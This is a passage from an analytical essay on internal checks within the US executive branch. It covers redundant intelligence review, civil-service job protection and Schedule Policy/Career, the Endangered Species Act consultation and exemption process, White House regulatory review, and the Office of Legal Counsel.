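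The dispute over aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001 shows what a separate judgement can contribute. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, such as conventional rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department. The agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 recorded both dissents. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the available evidence had pointed to rockets.

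Here a rival office with the expertise and an independent view caught the error. But most of the agencies still accepted the CIA's position. The Energy Department also weakened its own objection by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The condition the dissenters lacked, of the five, was an objection with force.

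Overlap grew quickly after 2001. In Responsible Statecraft (2021), a former intelligence officer recalled that most of one manager's branch had to switch from an unrelated subject to terrorism. People began "tripping over each other", while many other subjects got less attention. A Washington Post investigation, which the Progressive Policy Institute summarised, counted 1,271 government organisations working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence, and found that many agencies did the same work.

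Two counterterrorism task forces handled the case of Major Nidal Hasan, but neither prevented him from killing 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, in 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan, the San Diego task force had found emails between Hasan and a foreign extremist and wanted an investigation, but the Washington task force had jurisdiction and gave the case a lower priority. Each task force thought the other was monitoring Hasan's later messages, and neither was.

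The Washington office read Hasan's army evaluations, which were all positive. His superiors had been under pressure not to give officers poor ratings, and the more detailed files stayed at his local base. Nobody from the task force looked at those files or spoke to his colleagues. Another office reading the same evaluations would probably have reached the same conclusion.

### When duplication pays

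Duplication is most useful when a missed error would do far more harm than a delay. It makes sense for a decision to launch a missile or to detain someone for years, but usually not for a routine purchase of office furniture. When delay would also do serious harm, requiring two objections to block a decision can work better than giving every office a veto, if more than one office understands the subject.

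The offices also need to be prone to different errors. They should collect at least some of their own information and write down their conclusions before they see anyone else's. A second office with the same mission may be enough if the likely problem is a slip, but a rival with different training is a better choice if the likely problem is a belief that a whole profession shares.

Each office also needs a reason to do its own work, and someone should test whether it does that work. Bunn recommended learning from mock attacks on nuclear sites and having independent teams design them, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. An agency could similarly plant errors in draft decisions and count how many each reviewer finds. The reviewers should not know which drafts contain planted errors, because people who work carefully when they know they are being tested may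 still relax afterwards.

The head of a hierarchy can still cause all the offices in it to fail together. Suppose three checks each hold 33% of the time, as in the earlier example. If they failed independently, at least one would hold about 70% of the time. But if they fail because the head can dismiss anyone who objects, the figure stays close to 33%, since she can dismiss three people almost as easily as one. Duplication therefore helps little against a determined head unless at least some of the reviewers are hard to dismiss.

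## Job protection for career officials

American civil-service law limits why and how a superior may dismiss a career official. This protection lowers the personal risk of objecting, but it does not give the official the power to block anything.

Suppose an official values keeping her job at 100 units and raising an objection at 10. If objecting carries a 5% chance of dismissal, she expects to lose 5 units, so she speaks. If the chance rises to 20%, she expects to lose 20 and stays quiet. The agency head may never have to dismiss her, because seeing one colleague leave can be enough to raise her estimate of the risk.

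### From patronage to tenure

For much of the nineteenth century, the winning party gave federal jobs to its supporters, which was known as the spoils system. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, and public anger helped reformers pass the Pendleton Act (1883). The act introduced competitive examinations and barred superiors from dismissing staff for refusing to give money or do political work for a party. It covered only about a tenth of federal jobs at first, but later presidents extended it.

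The act left superiors largely free to dismiss people for other reasons. Its supporters expected examinations to remove most of the temptation, since a superior who could not choose the replacement would gain less from dismissing someone. In 1912 Congress added broader protection by limiting dismissals to causes that would "promote the efficiency of the service" and requiring written reasons.

The Civil Service Reform Act (1978) created most of the present system. A single commission had both managed the workforce and heard employees' appeals, and Congress separated these powers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) now sets personnel policy, and the Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals. The Office of Special Counsel investigates prohibited practices, such as retaliation against whistleblowers, and can bring cases before the Board.

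### What a dismissal requires

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), employees in the competitive service, and some outside it, generally have notice and appeal rights once they have served a qualifying period. New employees on probation usually lack them.

An agency that wants to dismiss a protected employee for misconduct must normally give her 30 days' written notice with its reasons. She can reply and bring a lawyer, and the agency must then issue a written decision. If she appeals to the Board, one of its judges hears the case and the agency must prove its charges. She can ask the Board's members to review the result, and then go to a federal appeals court. For poor performance, an agency can use a different procedure that requires less evidence, but it must first give the employee a chance to improve.

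These rules give a protected official security against dismissal and some backing from outside her agency, which are two of the five conditions. Both protections have gaps. An agency can often move her to a worse job without giving her a right of appeal. The Board belongs to the executive branch, and after President Trump removed one of its members in 2025, for months it had too few members to decide cases.

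### The Foreign Service model

In the Foreign Service, which Katyal took as his model, diplomats enter by competitive examination and receive tenure after a board reviews their work. Selection boards, made up largely of other officers, then rank them for promotion. Officers who go too long without promotion have to leave, so the system does not protect weak performers indefinitely. The system mainly changes who judges officers, which addresses Katyal's worry about who controls promotion, though the President still chooses ambassadors.

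The State Department also has a Dissent Channel, which it created in 1971 during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can send a message to the department's policy planning staff, who must reply. The department's rules forbid retaliation. The required reply gives an objection a little force, but senior officials can then carry on as before. In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama kept his policy. About 1,000 signed a dissent in 2017 against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said the signers should accept the programme or leave.

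### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

The 1978 act denies appeal rights to people in "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating" positions. Administrations had long applied this exception to political appointees. In October 2020, President Trump signed an order that applied it to career officials too, in a new category called Schedule F.

Few agencies acted on the order before Trump left office, but their responses show how much discretion its wording gives agencies over whom to reclassify. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to reclassify 579 employees and the National Labor Relations Board proposed none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026).

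President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. In April 2024, his administration adopted a rule that limited the exception to political posts and let employees appeal if an agency reclassified them against their will. Trump revived Schedule F on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career.

The 2024 rule delayed the loss of job protections for career officials, since OPM had to replace it before agencies could move positions into the new category. OPM proposed a new rule in April 2025 and received more than 40,000 comments. About 94% opposed the change and 5% supported it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*. OPM issued the final rule in February 2026 and rescinded the 2024 protections. By then, agencies had suggested about 50,000 positions for the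 new category, roughly 2% of the federal workforce.

Under the final rule, the President chooses the positions, whereas earlier plans left the choice to OPM. On June 3, 2026, Trump signed the order that moved about 8,000 employees. An official estimated that 97% of the jobs are at grade GS-15, the top of the general pay scale, or higher (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*).

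That is about 16% of the original estimate and 0.4% of the civilian workforce. The listed positions are spread unevenly across agencies. For *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the law professor Nick Bednar counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies in the order's 229-page appendix. Several people can hold the same position. The Office of Management and Budget, which helps the President control spending and regulation, had 137 listed positions and 518 employees, while the Department of Agriculture had 81 listed positions and more than 74,000 employees.

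Bednar found that, besides senior policy advisers, the appendix covers many managers of procurement, personnel and budgets, as well as epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He argues that control over managers gives the President more control over the daily work of their staff, most of whom keep their job protection.

The number of converted positions will probably grow. A senior official said in June that the administration had no more positions in the pipeline, but by August agencies were advertising jobs as Schedule Policy/Career or planned for it, according to *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner 2026). The State Department was looking for more posts to convert, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman 2026). Outsiders have struggled to check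 even the scope of the June order because the administration published so little about it, according to *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner 2026).

### What reclassified officials lose

The table compares an official who has full protection with one in the new category.

| | Protected career official | Schedule Policy/Career official |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | On merit | On merit |
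| Grounds for dismissal | Misconduct, poor performance or another valid cause | At will |
| Notice and chance to reply | Required by statute | No statutory right |
| Appeal against dismissal | Merit Systems Protection Board | None to the Board |
| Retaliation complaints | Office of Special Counsel | The employing agency |

Officials cannot appeal the reclassification itself. Those who allege discrimination or retaliation can still sue in federal district court, according to OPM officials cited by Federal News Network. OPM prohibits loyalty tests, political discrimination and use of the category for mass layoffs, and it has promised to review agencies' actions.

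The change in the last row of the table weakens the remaining safeguards. Suppose an official reports that her agency's head steered a contract to a friend, and the head then dismisses her. The Special Counsel used to investigate such cases from outside the agency. Now the agency investigates under its own procedures, and the investigators may work for the head she accused. OPM has supplied a model policy that bans retaliation, but the same ban is weaker when the accused person's subordinates enforce it.

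In the June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump also told agency heads to set aside a separate bonus pool for these officials. The bonuses may reward excellent work, but they also allow a superior who can dismiss an official without a hearing to reward her for compliance.

### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

The government argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that their vote counts for less if the thousands of officials he depends on can obstruct him and keep their jobs. In the final rule, OPM cited "widespread reports of career staff resistance to Trump administration policies", including leaks of documents to the press. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that officials could hold any political views as long as they carried out lawful orders. The administration says the change would help a Democratic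 president just as much.

It also argues that agencies find it too hard to remove bad employees. According to figures in the White House order, barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. Two-thirds of senior executives report that their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. A weak official in a senior post can do more damage than a weak clerk. These surveys measure what managers believe, which may differ from what the law allows, but a manager who expects to fail probably won't try to remove anyone.

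Critics accept that some employees perform badly but prefer other remedies, such as better training for managers and more flexible personnel rules. They doubt that the new category will be used only against poor performance and obstruction. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, warned that the administration could use it to replace experts with loyal supporters. Bednar compared the threat to the spoils system. Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit groups file amended complaint in suit to preserve merit-based civil service* (2026) quotes a whistleblower advocate who expects many officials to stay silent if superiors can retaliate against them.

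The two sides disagree most about who should bear the burden of proof. The old rules required an agency to show that an official deserved dismissal, which protected some officials who did deserve it. Agencies no longer need to give a reason, so an official who believes she was dismissed for refusing an unlawful order may have little evidence. She must still find a court that will hear her case and prove it there. Promises not to dismiss people for their politics are therefore hard to check, even if the current director of OPM is sincere.

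### Evidence on performance

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis asked whether programmes do better under appointees or career managers. He used the scores, from 0 to 100, that President George W. Bush's budget office gave about 600 federal programmes for their design, planning, management and results. Programmes under political appointees scored several points lower on average, even after Lewis adjusted for differences between the programmes and their agencies. Career managers' longer service and greater experience in the same bureau explained part of the gap.

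The scores came from the President's staff, who had no obvious reason to favour career managers. But managers weren't randomly assigned, and a president may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble. The comparison also doesn't test Schedule Policy/Career directly, because the people in it are still career officials hired on merit. It is relevant if weaker protection makes experienced managers leave sooner.

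*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) links federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data to study officials whose politics differ from the President's. Political appointees left in large numbers when the presidency changed parties, but the paper finds no such cycle among career officials. Many career officials therefore worked for a president from the other party.

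To find out whether this affected officials' work, the researchers compared government contracts managed by the same official under presidents of her own party and of the other party, so stable differences in ability between officials could not explain the result. When the official and the President belonged to different parties, cost overruns were larger by about 8% of the average overrun.

This study supports the government's claim that political disagreement can make officials less effective, even in jobs with little connection to policy. It also supports the critics, because the loss of effectiveness was modest and the career service kept its experienced staff when the presidency changed hands. Its evidence points to lower morale, which a threat of dismissal might worsen. The study cannot show how often officials obstruct policies, since contract managers rarely decide them. Bernstein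 and Rodríguez's interviews are more relevant to that question. Nobody they interviewed described obstruction as frequent, but they interviewed only 39 people.

### The EPA dissent letter

Events at the EPA in 2025 show how much protection officials had before the new category took effect. In June, hundreds of employees, many of them anonymously, signed a public letter that accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters. In early July the agency put about 140 signers on leave and began an investigation, saying it would not tolerate career staff who undermined the administration's agenda. It later dismissed several of them and suspended others without pay. Six dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December, arguing that the agency had punished them for protected speech.

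Signers who had finished their probation still had the ordinary rights to notice and appeal, which let them contest a penalty afterwards but did not keep the agency from removing them from their work within days. An employee who eventually wins such an appeal may have missed the decisions she was objecting to, and her colleagues have seen what happened to her. The letter was public, unlike a message through the Dissent Channel. An agency has a stronger claim to limit public criticism than private advice, but the EPA's response could discourage both.

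### The "loyalty question"

A head can also weaken career officials' independence through hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) introduced an essay question that asked applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would help advance it. Applicants who disagreed with all of the orders had to pretend otherwise or risk being rejected. Over time, such a question could fill protected posts with people who have little wish to object.

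Three unions sued. According to AFGE, the largest federal employees' union and the lead plaintiff, Judge George O'Toole ruled on September 11, 2026 that the question likely violated the First Amendment, and blocked it nationwide for jobs at grade GS-5 and above. *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reports that he found he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had. A week later, OPM told agencies to disregard those answers, and it has since replaced the question. An outside enforcer, the court, changed the government's behaviour, but only after many people had applied under the old rule.

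### The lawsuits over Schedule Policy/Career

Challengers argue that Congress meant the exception for political posts, and that the President cannot extend it to career managers and scientists. They also argue that current employees have a legal right to their job protection, which the government cannot take away without a hearing. The government replies that Congress excluded policy-influencing positions in 1978 and let the President make "necessary" exceptions to the competitive service.

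Courts can strike down an agency's action if the agency failed to explain it adequately, and in *NTEU v. Horner* a federal appeals court rejected an earlier OPM reclassification on this ground. But the statute that allows such challenges does not treat the President as an agency. The Congressional Research Service explains that having the President move the positions himself therefore raises doubts about whether courts can review the move in this way.

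Bednar suspects that the administration also kept the first list short for legal reasons. Judges may find it easier to accept that a senior supervisor influences policy than that a junior scientist does. A favourable ruling on about 8,000 senior posts could then help the government defend a much longer list.

In its final rule, OPM also makes the constitutional argument that some career officials have enough authority that the President needs the power to remove them. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled against dismissals based solely on Article II of the Constitution (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026), but did not decide whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful.

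Three main suits over the category are still at an early stage:

- In *Government Accountability Project v. OPM*, the government asked the court in August 2026 to dismiss the case and filed its final reply on November 6. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* page showed no ruling by mid-November.
- In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*, which the union filed on the day Trump revived the policy, the government asked for dismissal on October 7, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.
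- In Maryland, public-service groups and unions combined their challenges in March, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026). By mid-October the judge had not decided whether to accept the new complaint, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows.

In the meantime, the June order applies. The lawsuits began in early 2025. That summer, two of the judges paused their cases because the government had not finished its rule, and a third let the plaintiffs wait for the rule. The administration then gave agencies seven days to complete the transfers. In August 2026, AFGE and three other unions filed another suit against a separate OPM rule that lets OPM declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and hear their appeals itself. If that rule survives, some officials outside Schedule Policy/Career will also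 have to appeal to the office that ordered their dismissal.

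## Mandatory consultation and clearance

A career official with a secure job can safely object to a decision, but only if she hears about it. Mandatory consultation addresses this by requiring one office to seek another's opinion or consent before acting. When the other office must consent, officials often call the process clearance.

Katyal wanted Congress to impose a duty to consult, but accepted that no statute could make a president follow the advice he received. The duty's effect depends on how strong it is and who can enforce it.

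### Informing, consulting and obtaining consent

| Duty | What the acting office must do | What happens if it ignores the duty |
|---|---|---|
| To inform | Tell the other office, usually before acting | The decision normally stands, though the officials responsible may face complaints or hearings |
| To consult and answer | Ask for an opinion and respond to it in writing | A court may cancel the decision, but the office can often make it again with better reasons |
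| To obtain consent | Get the other office's approval | The decision has no legal effect, or the people who carry it out break the law |

Katyal's examples of a duty to inform include the rule that the President must report a covert action to Congress after he approves it and before it begins. Members of Congress then know about the operation but cannot stop it simply by objecting. A duty to obtain consent is much stronger. A special committee can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act, but it may not consider an exemption if the Secretary of State certifies that granting it would break a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

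The last column of the table applies only if someone other than the head can enforce the duty. If the duty exists only in the head's own orders, the head can waive it, however strictly it is worded.

### Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act

Section 7 of the act forbids federal agencies to put a protected species' survival at risk. It also makes them consult one of two expert agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Service for land and freshwater species or the National Marine Fisheries Service for marine species. Both belong to the executive branch, so this is an internal check. It works as follows:

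1. An agency that wants to build, fund or license a project asks the expert agency about its effects. If they agree that it is unlikely to harm a protected species, this informal consultation ends the matter.
2. Otherwise, formal consultation begins. Until it ends, the agency may not commit resources irreversibly in a way that rules out alternatives.
3. The expert agency issues a biological opinion, which states whether the project is likely to jeopardise a species' survival or damage habitat that the government has designated as critical to it.
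4. If it finds jeopardy, it must look for "reasonable and prudent alternatives". These have to serve the project's purpose, lie within the agency's legal powers, and be economically and technologically feasible.
5. If it finds no jeopardy, or finds an alternative, it sets conditions for limiting the harm. An agency that follows them does not break the law if the project then kills some of the animals.
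6. If there is no alternative, or the agency rejects the ones on offer, it can apply to the committee for an exemption.

The ban on irreversible commitments keeps the agency from pouring the concrete first and asking for an opinion afterwards.

A biological opinion is formally only advice. But in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court noted that an agency ignores one at its own peril and that of its employees, because anyone who knowingly kills a protected animal without legal authorization can face fines or prison. Section 7's duty to consult therefore works almost like a duty to obtain consent.

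The act also lets any person sue an agency to enforce it, usually after 60 days' notice, and people can challenge the biological opinion itself. For example, when the marine agency issued an opinion on oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, environmental groups sued because they thought it understated the danger to wildlife, while Louisiana and industry groups sued because they thought it overstated the danger.

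### The dam and the snail darter

*TVA v. Hill* (1978) showed how much force section 7 could have. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when the government listed the snail darter, a three-inch fish living in the river, as endangered. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the dam. The executive branch was divided. The Justice Department defended the dam but attached the Interior Department's opposing view to its brief.

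The Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. It held that Congress had meant to save species "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the fish against the money already spent. The biologists had the expertise and the statute gave their objection legal force, but they needed the court to stop a determined agency.

Congress responded within months by creating the exemption committee. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, which it considered a poor investment even at that late stage. Congress then exempted the dam through a spending bill, and the Authority finished building it.

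### Few refusals

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act rarely stops a project, despite its reputation for doing so. *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. About 92% were informal. Only two of the 6,829 formal consultations found that the proposed action would jeopardize a species. One concerned fire retardant in national forests and the other a large water project in California, and both could go ahead after changes. The median informal consultation took 13 days, and the median formal one took 62.

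Refusals were once more common. Li (2017), in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*, cites an earlier study of 73,560 consultations between 1987 and 1991. The study found that about 2,000 projects went through formal consultation, 350 received findings of jeopardy, and section 7 finally blocked 18. Two unusual consultations produced 63% of the jeopardy findings. Excluding those two leaves about 130 findings, or 6.5% of the formal cases. At that rate, the later period would have produced about 440 jeopardy findings instead of two.

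One explanation is that agencies learned to comply early, since an agency that expects a refusal has good reason to change a project before submitting it. In 2013, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers planned measures to protect three species on the lower Mississippi. Five months later, it committed to them in its consultation on flood control and shipping, and the Service quickly found no jeopardy.

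Li doubted that this explained everything. He worried that the Service, short of money and under political pressure, was approving controversial projects that needed further changes. He asked in Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not* (2015) why the Service had "virtually ceased" to find that any project threatened a species' survival.

The number of refusals cannot show whether agencies feared the Service or the Service had become timid, because it would be low in either case. Li cites more helpful evidence, a study of 4,048 opinions on fish that the two expert agencies issued between 2005 and 2009, which found jeopardy in about 7%. Many of the same builders deal with both agencies, so early compliance alone probably cannot explain the Service's rate of 0.03%. Threatened fish may face more dangerous projects than other species do, but timidity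 was probably also part of the reason.

Consultation can still catch harm that an agency underestimates in its own project. Evans, Malcom and Li's *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* covers 24,893 consultations by the marine agency between 2000 and 2017. The marine agency's biologists disagreed with the proposing agency about a project's effects in 21% of cases, and in 71% of those the proposing agency had underestimated the harm. If agencies had judged their own projects, they would have understated the harm in about 15% of cases, or roughly 3,700 times. This calculation treats the biologists' view as correct, and the study did not measure whether the species benefited.

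Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, and used their results to argue that the law does little economic damage. A published reply, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*, disputed that inference. A project still counts as having gone ahead even if its sponsor had to redesign it at great expense.

### The exemption committee

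People call the committee the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species survives. Its members are six senior federal officials, including the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, and one person from each affected state. The President appoints the state members and can dismiss the federal ones. An exemption needs five votes, so the federal members can grant one without any state's support.

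The ordinary procedure limits how they can use those votes. After a public hearing and a written report, they must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters regionally or nationally, and that nobody made an irreversible commitment too early. They must also order measures to reduce the harm.

Before 2026 the committee had granted only two exemptions, in 1979 and 1992. The second, for timber sales in the habitat of the northern spotted owl, led to a lawsuit over claims that the White House had privately pressured members. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that the President and his staff may not lobby members privately about a pending application. The government later withdrew its application.

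On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least quarterly to consider applications. It did not meet until March 31, 2026, and then it acted under a national security provision that had never been used, rather than on an application. The act says that the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security, a term the act does not define. Secretary Pete Hegseth made that finding for oil and gas activities in the Gulf, and all six federal members voted for the exemption. They said the law gave them no choice, according to E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*.

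The 2025 biological opinion found that ships serving the oil and gas industry were likely to jeopardise Rice's whale. About 51 of the whales remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The opinion offered an alternative that allowed drilling to continue. Hegseth acknowledged that production faced no immediate halt but argued that the government should remove the threat of one before a court struck down the opinion. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* notes that he supported his claim about disruption to long-term planning with only one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit.

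The exemption covers existing leases and new ones through 2029. In its order (*Endangered Species Committee*, Federal Register, 2026), the committee concluded that its usual tests do not apply after a national security finding. It said existing protective measures would continue, but according to the Harvard analysis, it is unclear how anyone could enforce them under the act.

The exemption also ended much of the earlier litigation. In April, a Louisiana judge who had ordered a new study of the whales withdrew the order (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026). In June, a Maryland judge dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion as moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026). By then, opponents had filed eight challenges to the exemption itself, and the two sides were arguing over which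 court should hear them (Bloomberg Law, *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*). In July, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the timing of a decision as uncertain.

The administration needed an exemption to get around the biologists' objection. If courts do not examine the national security finding closely, a president can obtain such an exemption through a Defense Secretary he can dismiss, without overruling or replacing any biologists.

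### Seven County and environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, but it doesn't stop them from approving a harmful one. Its force comes largely from the risk that a court will find the study inadequate and cancel the approval.

The Supreme Court reduced that risk in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after producing an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court cancelled the approval because the board had not adequately examined the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, with three justices giving narrower reasons. The majority told courts to defer substantially to agencies on what to study and in how much detail. It added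 that a flawed study need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject the project.

Suppose an agency spends 10 units of effort on a careful study and loses 50 if its approval is cancelled. If a hasty study has a 30% chance of leading to cancellation, the agency expects to lose 15 units by rushing, so it does the careful study. If the chance falls to 10%, it expects to lose only 5 and has reason to rush. The majority worried about the opposite problem, that fear of lawsuits had made studies longer and let opponents delay useful projects for years.

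Section 7 is less exposed to this ruling because it forbids agency actions likely to jeopardize protected species, as well as requiring consultation. Courts still review its procedures. In March 2026 a federal court struck down four provisions of the government's section 7 regulations and restored older versions, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

### White House regulatory review

Clearance can also strengthen the head's control. Since 1981, agencies have had to send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, in the Office of Management and Budget. Under President Clinton's 1993 order, these include rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and some others. The office examines the costs and benefits, collects comments from other agencies and can send a draft back. An agency generally cannot publish the rule until the review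 ends.

This review resembles a duty to obtain consent, but the President's own staff give the consent. The review can catch an agency's honest mistakes, and comments from other departments may improve a rule, but the review is a poor defence against a bad rule that the President wants. Courts do not enforce the duty, because Clinton's order gives outsiders no right to sue over it. The President can enforce it by dismissing an agency head who ignores the review.

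Earlier presidents had left independent commissions out of this review. In February 2025, Trump extended it to them through Executive Order 14215. He also directed the budget office to set performance standards for the commissions' heads and review the commissions' spending. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but not its regulation of banks. Trump defended both this change and Schedule Policy/Career on the grounds of accountability to voters.

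Commissioners who defied the order could still rely on for-cause protection when the president signed it, but they probably cannot since *Trump v. Slaughter*. A commission now needs White House clearance even for a rule the White House opposes, and its members risk dismissal if they issue the rule without it.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department, handles legal clearance. It advises the President and agencies, reviews draft executive orders, and settles legal disputes between agencies. Its opinions bind officials throughout the executive branch. According to Cluchey's *Transparency in OLC Statutory Interpretation*, OLC usually does not have to tell Congress or the public when it decides that a statute does not apply to the executive.

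Katyal's main objection was that OLC acts as both lawyer and judge. A lawyer looks for a legal way to do what the client wants, while a judge should be impartial. OLC's leaders are political appointees who attend White House meetings, and they may later have to rule on another agency's complaint about a plan they helped to develop. Katyal wrote in *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* that nobody wants an adviser who has ruled against him. OLC also often hears only from the agency that asked for the opinion.

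The dispute over the Geneva Conventions shows the problem. When the State Department discovered John Yoo's opinion, its legal adviser strongly disagreed, and Colin Powell complained to the White House. The Attorney General defended Yoo, who worked in his department, and the President adopted Yoo's position without any neutral lawyer deciding between the two sides.

OLC has sometimes resisted a president. In 2004 a new head of the office, also a Bush appointee, withdrew its 2002 opinion permitting harsh interrogation, but only after it had leaked. Johnsen (2007) cites principles for guiding the office that she and other former OLC lawyers published in December 2004. Also that year, the Justice Department refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme as lawful. President Bush first renewed the programme with his own counsel's signature instead. He agreed to changes within days,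 after the deputy attorney general, the FBI director and others prepared to resign. Those threats gave the refusal its force, and no clearance rule could have guaranteed them.

### Katyal's Director of Adjudication

Katyal proposed that OLC keep its advisory role and that a Director of Adjudication take over its judging role. The Director would be removable only for cause and would serve a four-year term that overlapped two presidential terms. More agencies could bring disputes to the Director, and individual employees might refer legal questions through a dissent channel. As with Katyal's other checks, the President could overrule the Director but would have to report the decision to Congress.

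A president might accept review by a neutral official because it could help him in court. The Bush administration asked judges to defer to its view of the Geneva Conventions, which it had reached in secret with advice from its own lawyers. Katyal thought judges would have had more reason to defer if a neutral official had first heard both sides and written a full opinion.

A common objection is that agencies would avoid an independent legal office, since asking OLC for advice is usually optional. Katyal replied that if agencies have overlapping responsibilities, a rival can bring the question instead. That works only if the rival knows what the agency is planning, so the Director would still depend on a duty to consult.

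Her job security is now a bigger problem. Katyal expected her position to be constitutional because the President could overrule her, but after *Trump v. Slaughter*, her for-cause protection would be legally doubtful. A president who could dismiss her might never need to overrule her in public, and Congress would then receive no report.

Executive Order 14215, by contrast, makes the President's and the Attorney General's legal interpretations binding on all executive branch employees, including those at independent commissions. An agency lawyer may not present a conflicting view as the government's position without permission from the President or the Attorney General.

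In early 2025, The New York Times reported that the White House had largely sidelined OLC while rapidly issuing orders. Later that year, OLC still wrote a classified opinion supporting military strikes on boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. A president who can choose when to consult his lawyers can avoid their objections and still use their approval. The duty to send draft orders to the Justice Department doesn't prevent this, because it comes from a 1962 executive order that a president can set aside.

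## Courts, legislatures and other outside enforcers

Mandatory consultation and job protection work better when someone outside the President's command can enforce them. Metzger (2009), in *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers*, argued that checks inside and outside the executive branch reinforce each other. She also found that the courts' separation-of-powers doctrine generally fails to connect the two. Judges usually ask whether the President had the power to act, and their answer seldom depends on whether his own experts had a chance to object.

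### What each side supplies

Courts and legislatures know little about an agency's decisions unless someone inside has written them down. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The Census Bureau's chief scientist had warned him in writing that the question would be costly and would give less accurate data than existing government records. States and advocacy groups sued, and in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court held that Ross could reject this advice. But emails and other internal records showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. The Court ruled that his stated reason was contrived, and the government dropped the question.

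Congress can create a checking office by statute, fund it, require it to report, and question its head at hearings. Courts can help an internal check even when nobody sues, because an agency lawyer who warns that a judge will overturn a decision is more persuasive if judges often do so.

Checks that reinforce each other can also weaken together. In *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, Koh (2025) attributes the growth of presidential power in foreign affairs to a combination of executive initiative, congressional acquiescence and judicial tolerance. He adds that lawyers inside the executive branch went along with President Trump in his first term. This resembles a common-cause failure, because a president whose party controls Congress, and who has chosen the Justice Department's leaders and many of the judges, may meet less resistance from all three at once.

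### Conditional deference

American courts often defer to the executive, meaning that they accept its judgement on facts, policy and national security instead of deciding afresh. Metzger considered whether courts should take internal checks into account. Under conditional deference, a court defers only to a decision that has passed the proper internal checks. Katyal relied on a similar arrangement in his case for a Director of Adjudication.

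Suppose a president wants to detain a group of foreigners as enemy fighters. Judges give his conclusion extra weight if lawyers at the State, Defense and Justice Departments have all reviewed the plan in writing, but none if he kept the plan from them. This gives him a reason to consult his departments even if nobody can order him to.

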